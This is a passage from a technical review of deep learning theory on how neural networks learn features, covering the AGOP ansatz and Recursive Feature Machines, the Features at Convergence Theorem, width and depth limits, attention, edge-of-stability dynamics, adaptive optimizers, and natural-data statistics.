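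On 12 face-recognition tasks, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with the leading eigenvector of WᵀW from a trained network's first layer. The algorithm never uses the network, so this is a prediction of a learned feature, though only of the strongest direction. RFMs also averaged 85.4 per cent accuracy on the 121 tables, compared with 83.8 per cent for the same kernel with M fixed and 79.4 per cent for neural networks. RFMs took 40 minutes for all the tables, while the networks took five hours.

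M corresponds only to a network's first layer, so the algorithm in this form doesn't predict features built from other features. It also sometimes performs worse than networks. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) proposes a modified version to close one such gap, on mathematical tasks with corrupted data.

### Modular addition without neurons

In *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), Neil Mallinar and colleagues applied RFMs to modular arithmetic. Test accuracy rose long after the algorithm had fitted its training data, much as in a grokking network. The learned matrix was block-circulant, meaning it was made of square blocks in which each row is the row above shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are sines and cosines, so this structure fits the Fourier features that networks learn on the task. *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives those features from sequential activation.

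In *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of the algorithm, with different formulas for updating M, on addition modulo 61. Both trained on the same half of all pairs for 75 iterations and reached 100 per cent test accuracy, but they learned different circulant matrices. The researchers conclude that generic random circulant matrices seem to be enough to generalize. The algorithm therefore finds the right type of feature but does not determine which frequencies a given network would use.

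### Iterations are not training time

Although the RFM's behaviour resembles grokking, its iterations could at most correspond to the part of a network's training that comes after it has fitted the data, because kernel regression with little or no regularization fits the training data in the first iteration. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to each training image to indicate its label, the RFM's training accuracy was 100 per cent throughout, while its test accuracy rose from 56 to 100 per cent.

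The linear case is simple enough to compare exactly. Take the kernel xᵀMx′, whitened inputs, plenty of data and α = ½, and let the k-th output have the target sₖxₖ. If mₖ is the k-th diagonal entry of M and λ is the strength of the regularization, kernel regression learns the slope sₖmₖ/(mₖ + λ). The AGOP contains the square of this slope, so the update is

mₖ → sₖmₖ/(mₖ + λ).

It settles at sₖ − λ, or at zero if sₖ is less than λ. Under gradient flow with weight decay λ, each mode of a two-layer linear network obeys du/dt = 2u(s − λ − u) from an aligned start, and its entry in WᵀW ends at exactly the same value. The paths are different, though. For λ = 0.1, the RFM gives:

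| Iteration | s = 1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.182 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.129 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.900 | 0.113 | 0.007 |
| Limit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

The RFM starts with every direction present and removes the unneeded ones, whereas a network with small initial weights adds the strongest direction first. Starting from u₀ = 0.001, the network's modes with s = 1 and s = 0.2 reach half their final values at t ≈ 3.8 and t ≈ 23, and the weakest mode never grows. Starting the RFM's M at 0.001 times the identity would also make the stronger modes grow first, but the first two would be half learned after three and seven iterations, a different ratio from the network's. The RFM is therefore better understood as a way to find the end state. Describing how WᵀW changes over time requires a dynamical model, which Turnbull and colleagues believe their polynomial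 model can provide.

### Why the two matrices align

If h = Wx are a layer's pre-activations, the chain rule gives ∇ₓf = Wᵀ∇ₕf. Averaging over the examples,

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average outer product of the gradients ∇ₕf. The ansatz is therefore a claim about K. If K is a multiple of the identity, the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW and α is 1. If K equals WWᵀ, the AGOP is (WᵀW)² and α is ½.

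Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove a case with α = 1. They show that in a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs, any first-layer weights, and very wide random layers on top, the average of K over the random output weights is a multiple of the identity. Because the theorem holds even when the first-layer weights are untrained noise, it doesn't explain how training determines them. The proof also needs the gradient-independence assumption, which underestimates feature learning in deep rich networks.

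In trained networks, K is often far from the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on a sum of products of neighbouring inputs among the first five coordinates. The correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93, although the eigenvalues of K varied widely. When they replaced K's eigenvectors with random ones but kept its eigenvalues, the correlation fell to 0.53, so training must have aligned K with W.

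They explain the alignment by looking at the first moments of gradient flow. Let Δ be the change in W since the start, let X list the training inputs as rows, and let E be a diagonal matrix of the errors. Up to a common factor of t²,

ΔᵀΔ ≈ XᵀE G E X,  ΔᵀKΔ ≈ XᵀE G² E X.

G is the gradient kernel, the matrix of inner products of ∇ₕf at pairs of training inputs. G and G² have the same eigenvectors, so the two changes tend to be similar from the first step. If all nonzero eigenvalues of G are equal, the two changes are exactly proportional.

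Beaglehole and colleagues prove that the correlation between the two early changes approaches one for a very wide two-layer network if the inputs are uniformly distributed on a high-dimensional sphere and the target has a linear part. The entries of G are then nearly equal, so both changes reduce to multiples of vvᵀ, where v = Σⱼ yⱼxⱼ is also the direction learned in a single large gradient step. The theorem therefore covers only the first direction the network learns, at the very start of training.

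The alignment also depends on the data. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed data sets in which XᵀEGEX and XᵀEG²EX differ strongly, and random matrix theory closely predicted how far the correlation fell. They also forced the first layer to move by a fixed amount in every step, which brought the correlation close to one even when the initial weights were large. This supports their explanation that the ansatz holds when the learned change in W becomes larger than the random initial weights.

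### Exponents for linear networks

For linear networks, the ansatz follows from the conservation law behind the exact solutions. Tansley and colleagues apply this law to L weight matrices that start, and therefore stay, balanced, meaning that W_{ℓ+1}ᵀW_{ℓ+1} = W_ℓW_ℓᵀ for neighbouring layers. The AGOP is W₁ᵀ⋯W_LᵀW_L⋯W₁, and replacing each inner product by the one from the layer below turns it into (W₁ᵀW₁)^L. Hence

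W₁ᵀW₁ = AGOP^(1/L)

at every moment of training. In the example with targets 4x₁ and x₂, the diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ is 4 and 1 with two layers, but 2 and 1 with four. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the imbalance as e^(−2λt), so the formula becomes accurate late in training. This conflicts with using a single exponent for networks of every depth.

A nonlinear network can violate the ansatz for every exponent. Tansley and colleagues give the example of the target φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), where φ is the ReLU and each combination of input signs is equally likely. Two hidden units, one for each input, can represent this target exactly, with WᵀW equal to the identity. Each entry of the gradient is 1 when the corresponding input is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each input is positive half the time and both are positive a quarter of the time, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal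 and ¼ off it. No positive power of this matrix is proportional to the identity. A wider network could satisfy the ansatz by adding units with zero outgoing weights, which change WᵀW but not the output, but weight decay would shrink the incoming weights of those units toward zero.

In this example, the cosine similarity between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP is still 0.97. A formula can therefore be wrong about whether the network treats two inputs separately or together even when the correlation is this high.

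### An exact condition at convergence

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the guess with a condition that follows from the end of training. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights, and that it has reached a point where the gradient is zero. For any layer with input h and weights W,

λW + (1/N) Σⱼ gⱼhⱼᵀ = 0,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the loss on example j with respect to Wh. Multiplying by Wᵀ turns Wᵀgⱼ into the gradient with respect to h, which gives

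WᵀW = −(1/(Nλ)) Σⱼ (∇ₕℓⱼ) hⱼᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT). In the two-weight model, weight decay stops the slope at u = s − λ, leaving a small error of λx on every input. The right-hand side is then (s − u)u/λ = u, which equals w², as the theorem predicts.

The FACT formula has no exponent to choose. In linear networks of several depths, its right-hand side had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 with W₁ᵀW₁ in every case, whereas the AGOP needed the power 1/L. But FACT holds at every stationary point, including the useless one where all weights are zero, and it requires the trained network's errors. It is a consistency condition and doesn't by itself predict which features the network will have. The same is true of the ansatz. Either can predict features only when an algorithm like the RFM uses it to solve for M from the data.

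### Where the two formulas disagree

In *FACT*, a later version of the paper, Boix-Adsera and colleagues compare the formulas on the first layer of deep ReLU networks. The table gives correlations with WᵀW after training. The last column uses a version of FACT that is symmetric, as WᵀW must be, even before training has fully converged:

| Training data | Weight decay | √AGOP | FACT | Symmetric FACT |
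|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.956 |
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0001 | 0.722 | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.001 | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.929 |

FACT does better in every row except the first. But FACT is a theorem, so the table doesn't test whether it is true. Training stopped once the loss on a batch fell to 0.001, so any FACT value below 1 shows that the network had not fully converged. The table does test the AGOP formula, whose value of 0.72 on CIFAR-10 is well below its values for the face images.

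Boix-Adsera and colleagues also designed a case in which the ansatz fails almost completely. A two-layer network with quadratic units learns the target 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0), and one in 100,000 has random entries from 0 to 2. At the common input, the target's gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP's diagonal entries are about 24 times larger for x₁ and x₂ than for x₃ and x₄. But the network still has to compute x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, to get the rare inputs right. The smallest weights that compute both terms make the diagonal entries of WᵀW about 14 times larger for x₃ and x₄ than for x₁ and x₂. After a million training steps, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was below 0.068 for the AGOP and 0.994 for FACT.

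The failure in this artificial example has a general cause. The AGOP weights a direction by how often and how strongly the output varies along it, whereas weight decay penalizes the weights needed to use that direction. On ordinary data the two are usually correlated. For kernels that depend on xᵀMx′, Boix-Adsera and colleagues show that the AGOP and FACT multiplied by M are the same sum over pairs of training examples, except for the factor that measures how similar the two examples are. In modular addition, the two similarity factors were almost proportional, with an R² of 0.987.

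This probably explains why the choice of formula makes so little difference in an RFM. On 120 tabular datasets, the versions based on FACT and the AGOP averaged 85.2 and 85.1 per cent accuracy, respectively. Both also identified the relevant coordinates in sparse parity, though the FACT version became unstable on that task if it kept running after it converged.

Nothing guarantees that FACT holds before convergence. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with WᵀW stayed low for most of training and rose sharply only near the end, so the experiments support it as a description of the final weights but not of how the features develop.

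## What natural data, finite size and practical optimizers add

The tractable methods leave out most of what practitioners use: moderate width, many layers, attention, large steps, adaptive optimizers and natural data. Each adds variables to a theory of features. Experiments show that some change the features very little, at least on simple tasks, while others undermine the theory's assumptions.

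### Finite width

Infinite-width theories are useful only if ordinary networks learn nearly the same features as much wider ones. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this with networks in μP scaling, using the widest one as a stand-in for the infinite limit. They looked for the width beyond which the loss curves hardly changed:

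| Task | Training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes, with randomly altered images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, a body of text | One pass | About 4,000 |

Practitioners use widths in this range. Besides having similar losses, wide networks gave similar outputs on individual test examples, and their feature kernels and attention matrices approached those of the widest network. In the image networks, training made the distribution of pre-activations clearly non-Gaussian, but its shape was almost the same at every large width. In the transformer, the distribution stayed close to Gaussian and only its mean and variance changed.

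On the harder tasks, the narrower networks fell behind later in training. Part of the gap came from random initialization. This part shrinks as 1/n, and averaging the outputs of many networks removes it. But averages of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, which Vyas and colleagues call the bias of narrower width.

A small calculation shows how such a bias can arise. In a lazy network with a single mode, the error decays as e^(−Kt), where K is the NTK. If K has a mean of 1 and varies between random starts as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average error is

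e^(−t) · e^(σ²t²/2).

For σ = 0.1, the averaged network's error is 13 per cent larger than the wide network's at t = 5 and 65 per cent larger at t = 10. Averaging removes the scatter but not the delay, because networks with a small K lag far behind and those with a large K don't offset them.

*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) reports that under μP, networks of width n approximate the infinite-width limit with an error of order 1/√n. The experiments show that the constant multiplying 1/√n depends on the task and grows during training. Networks that apply the same weight matrix many times are more sensitive to finite width. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026) cites a result that deviations from the limit in recurrent networks build up over about √n steps, or roughly 30 steps at a width of 1,000. For ordinary deep networks, the large-width expansion breaks down only at a depth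 comparable to the width.

Repeated data causes a different problem. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks for many passes on 200,000 images, the training losses did not converge to a common curve even at the largest widths, although test performance did. Lauditi and colleagues argue that the usual infinite-width limit is too optimistic when the amount of data far exceeds the model's capacity. A theory of that regime has to account for the ratios of width and number of examples to the input dimension. They have such a theory for linear networks, but not yet for nonlinear ones.

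These experiments are good evidence that a wide-network limit describes features in real networks early in training and on easy tasks, but they don't test whether anyone can calculate that limit.

### Depth

Most modern deep networks are residual, which means that each layer adds its output to the current activations instead of replacing them. In a network with L layers,

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + L^(−p) · W_ℓ φ(h_{ℓ−1}) / √n.

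Theorists study p = 1 and p = ½, which affect activations differently even before training. If φ is linear and the weights are random with variance one, each layer multiplies the average squared activation by 1 + L^(−2p). With p = ½, the total factor across all L layers is 2.59 for L = 10 and 2.70 for L = 100, and it approaches e as L grows. With p = 1, the total factor is 1.10 for L = 10 and 1.01 for L = 100, and it approaches 1.

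With p = 1, the random parts cancel, and the activations change smoothly with depth. Training can still have a large effect because its contributions are aligned across layers. With p = ½, the randomness remains, and the activations follow a diffusion process through the layers. Simon and colleagues report that transformers in the two limits converge to qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't clear which limit is more important.

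In the limit of infinite depth, the layer number becomes a continuous variable, so the kernels of dynamical mean-field theory depend on depth as well as on inputs and training times. Backpropagation uses the same random weights as the forward pass, and the response functions in the mean-field equations account for the resulting correlation. Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) show in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* that this correlation becomes negligible at large depth when p = ½. During training, it adds only about 1/L² per layer, whereas the main effect of training adds about 1/L. Over 100 layers, the correlation adds about 0.01 in total and the main effect about 1, ignoring constants.

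The gradient-independence assumption therefore becomes correct in this limit, although it underestimates feature learning in deep rich networks of fixed depth. Yao and colleagues call the resulting equations neural feature dynamics. They prove that, under some technical conditions, the training of finite networks converges to these equations as width and depth grow.

One experiment tested the role of the reused weights by training pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, one ordinary and the other using an independent draw of the initial weights in its backward pass. The two loss curves nearly coincided in residual networks with p = ½, even at moderate depth, but not in plain deep networks or in residual networks without the depth factor.

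This is one of the few cases where making a network more realistic makes its theory simpler. The remaining equations still need kernels that compare features and gradients across examples and training steps, so solving them is not a short calculation. The proof covers only blocks with a single weight matrix, which excludes transformer blocks because they have several.

### Attention

An attention layer computes how much each token in a sequence should draw on every other token. For a sequence of 1,000 tokens, each attention head produces a table of a million numbers that changes with the input. A theory of features has to include these tables or a summary of them.

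One approach treats attention heads like neurons, so that when there are many heads, a distribution over them can replace the individual ones. Blake Bordelon, Hamza Chaudhry and Cengiz Pehlevan have taken such limits with dynamical mean-field theory. But a transformer can also grow in the size of each head or the length of the context, and Simon and colleagues note that how these limits interact still needs clarifying. In their width experiments, Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed and enlarged each head, so the agreement they found in the attention matrices doesn't test the many-head limit.

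Attention also has a conserved quantity that theorists can use. The scores in a head depend on its key matrix W_K and its query matrix W_Q only through the product W_Kᵀ W_Q. Under gradient flow,

W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ

therefore stays constant, just as the imbalance between layers does in a linear network. This holds for ordinary attention, including the softmax function that turns scores into weights.

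For linear attention, which omits the softmax, *Alternating Gradient Flows* predicts the order in which heads learn the principal components of the input. Fabrizio Boncoraglio and colleagues solved a model in which a single attention head learns from a teacher head. Lauditi and colleagues summarize its main result as phase transitions in the key and query matrices, with a link to generalization. The solution describes heads only after training. Neither result covers a transformer with many softmax layers, where one head's output becomes another head's input.

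### Large steps

Almost all the equations in this subject assume gradient flow, but full-batch gradient descent with an ordinary learning rate η usually stops following it. Whether it does depends on η and the sharpness S, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. On a quadratic loss ½Sx², each step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step.

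In neural networks, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. In an example from *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), the sharpness of a vision transformer trained with η = 0.01 reached the threshold of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights began to oscillate and the loss went up. Then the sharpness fell below the threshold and the oscillation died down. This cycle kept repeating, so the sharpness stayed near 2/η while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

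The third derivative of the loss explains why training doesn't diverge. Suppose the weights oscillate by a distance x around a centre w, along the direction u with the largest curvature. The gradient is then approximately

∇L + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S.

Over a full oscillation, x averages to zero but x² doesn't, so the centre moves as

dw/dt = −∇L − ½⟨x²⟩∇S.

The oscillation therefore pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. If its size adjusts so that S stays exactly at 2/η, then ⟨x²⟩ = −2(∇L·∇S)/|∇S|². On average, the weights then follow gradient flow with a curvature penalty, and the training dynamics determine the penalty's strength. Cohen and colleagues call such an averaged equation a central flow. Their derivation is informal, but the flows accurately predicted long training runs of several practical architectures.

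Large steps can change the features too, as the two-weight model shows. Gradient flow conserves the imbalance a² − w², but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²e², where e is the current error. Take a target slope of 1, a starting slope of 0.001 and an imbalance of 10, with the larger weight on the output side. With η = 0.25, the threshold is 8, but the solution that gradient flow finds has a sharpness of 10.2. Running the steps by hand gives:

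| | Gradient flow | Gradient descent, η = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Final imbalance | 10 | 3.8 |
| Final sharpness | 10.2 | 4.3 |
| Final feature kernel w² | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Both runs learn the same function, but the feature kernel ends up two and a half times as large with the larger step size. The model overshoots for a few steps and then settles well below the threshold, as in the catapult effect.

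A central flow lets theorists keep using differential equations when steps are large, but it has at least as many unknowns as the network has weights, so it doesn't reduce the problem of features to a few variables. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic nonlinear networks. The flows also describe training on the full data set, whereas practitioners use random batches. According to Simon and colleagues, when steps are small, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path nearly unchanged. They list the effect of curvature on the learned features as an open question.

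Some of this carries over to wide networks. Vyas and colleagues found that sharpness followed similar curves at different large widths. In deep linear networks, Lauditi and colleagues predicted the largest stable learning rate from the top eigenvalue of the NTK. This learning rate was nearly independent of width in μP but varied strongly with width in the NTK scaling.

### Adaptive optimizers

Large language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A full description of the training state therefore needs three numbers per weight instead of one. Muon works on each weight matrix as a whole, keeping the singular directions of the update but making its singular values approximately equal.

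This can overturn the predictions of gradient flow, even in a linear network. Take the aligned start in which each mode k has one incoming weight wₖ and one outgoing weight aₖ. An idealized Muon without momentum moves every wₖ and aₖ at the same constant speed until the mode is learned. For two modes that start at u₀ = 0.001, the times to reach half of the final value are:

| Update rule | Strong mode, s = 3 | Weak mode, s = 1 |
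|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 1.33 | 3.45 |
| Equalized updates | 1.19 | 0.68 |

The two rows use different time units, so only the order within each row matters. Under gradient flow, the strong mode grows exponentially faster. With equalized updates, both modes grow equally fast, and the weak one finishes first because it has a shorter distance to grow. In a diagonal network, Adam without its running averages follows the same rule, since each weight moves by a fixed amount in a direction that depends only on the sign of its gradient. These calculations assume a special initialization, but they show that the "strongest first" order depends partly on the optimizer.

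The best-developed theory of an adaptive optimizer is for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. Cohen and colleagues derive a central flow showing that RMSProp adapts its step sizes to the local curvature and also moves towards regions where it can take larger steps. This flow describes how the weights and curvature change during training, but not how the features change.

Most of the other results concern learning rates. *Extending μP* (2026) derives scaling rules for several optimizers and finds that the same learning rate can work for small language models of different widths. As depth increased, the best learning rate stabilized for AdamW and Sophia but kept oscillating for ADOPT, LAMB and Shampoo. If the best settings don't converge, a single infinite-depth theory may not describe all these optimizers equally well. Simon and colleagues consider it unexplained why Adam and Muon consistently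 outperform simpler methods on language models.

### Natural data

Every theory of features needs some description of the data, and the usual choice is a Gaussian distribution, which is fully specified by its means and covariances. Means and covariances are enough to calculate how linear networks learn on squared loss. For word2vec-like models, a table of how often words occur together is enough.

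A nonlinear network can use information that a Gaussian substitute does not preserve. Suppose one class of inputs takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. A second class takes the value 0 half the time, and +√2 and −√2 a quarter of the time each. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so their Gaussian substitutes are identical, but a small ReLU network can tell the real classes apart perfectly. The lowest moment that distinguishes them is the fourth, which is 1 for the first class and 2 for the second.

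Adding fourth moments to a theory greatly increases the number of quantities in it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 308,000 different variances and covariances but about 16 billion fourth moments. To build a usable theory, researchers have to find the few combinations that matter.

Edge detectors, the standard example of learned image features, probably depend on such higher statistics. If a Gaussian model of images treats all positions alike, its covariance is diagonal in a basis of waves that extend across the whole image, so nothing in the model singles out a short edge at one place. Real images also have sparse and multiscale structure, which Simon and colleagues list among the properties that images share with audio. Text has its own regularities, such as the power law that word frequencies follow (Zipf's law). Theorists model both images and text as hierarchies of parts.

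No one has yet shown which statistics suffice for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues suspect that models often learn from a small set of them, but they leave open whether the set changes with the architecture or during training.

The number of outputs also matters. The outlier description by Lauditi and colleagues worked on CIFAR-10 but failed for language models, so a theory tested only on small image datasets can miss a change that affects most of the weight matrix.

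### Whether a simple theory is possible

Simon and colleagues think that these complications hide a simple theory, which they call learning mechanics. One of their arguments is that very different systems end up alike. Diffusion models (image generators that start from random noise) with transformer and convolutional designs can produce nearly identical images from the same noise. Language and vision models also develop more similar internal representations as they improve. If many systems share a behaviour, its explanation should depend only on what they have in common and be simpler than a full account of any one of them.

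The evidence for similar representations is less clear than the evidence for similar images. Simon and colleagues cite recent work showing that the apparent convergence depends on how researchers measure similarity. Even if all networks learned the same features, it wouldn't follow that a short calculation could find them. The shared cause might be the structure of natural data, which still lacks a good theory. Simon and colleagues respond to the claim that the field needs a theory of data instead by saying that it needs both.

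For their second argument, they propose that practical networks are rough approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. If so, finite size should save computation but generally make performance worse. A general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute the idea. The width experiments mostly support it, since wider networks did better on fresh data. With repeated data, overfitting sometimes reversed this trend, but that doesn't refute the idea, because stopping training earlier might give the same benefit as using a smaller network.

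Rubin and colleagues are more pessimistic. They describe a "curse of details": architecture, activation function, data and training procedure all affect the result, so they consider an accurate theory that accounts for all of them unlikely. Solvable models don't get around this, in their view, because solvability is fragile and a small step towards realism usually destroys it. They therefore aim only for scaling exponents, and illustrate why with an integral. For any function g with a finite integral,

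∫ g(x/P) dx = P · ∫ g(z) dz.

Doubling P doubles the result for any g, although the value itself depends on every detail of g. Similarly, one may be able to predict that the number of examples a network needs will quadruple without knowing that number.

Learning mechanics partly addresses this. Simon and colleagues don't want a theory that includes every detail, which they compare to a map as large as the world. Central flows also show that accurate numerical predictions are possible for practical networks, but they take the network's own loss function as an input, so they still depend on the network's details. In physics, too, universality typically fixes exponents while other quantities depend on the material. The argument from universality may therefore support the modest aim of Rubin and colleagues better than the hope for a theory of the whole training path.

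The exponents in the measured scaling laws of large models don't look like simple fractions, and no framework reliably predicts them from the data and the architecture. An exponent is also little help in identifying what a feature is unless someone has already proposed the candidate patterns.

Other critics accept that some theory will emerge but doubt that it will cover much of deep learning. Its clearest practical success is a set of rules for transferring learning rates between model sizes, which engineers could have found by trial and error or simple heuristics. A theory of coarse averages also can't show which algorithm a particular network uses, which an auditor would want to know.

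Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but expect partial theories to be useful sooner. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and give each field different questions. That division is reasonable, but features concern both fields. A theory could correctly predict a network's loss, sharpness and best learning rate and still fail to predict its features. Theory can explain features, as it has in modular addition, where theorists have derived the Fourier features that interpretability researchers found. However, they knew the exact structure of the task, and nobody has a comparable description of photographs or text.
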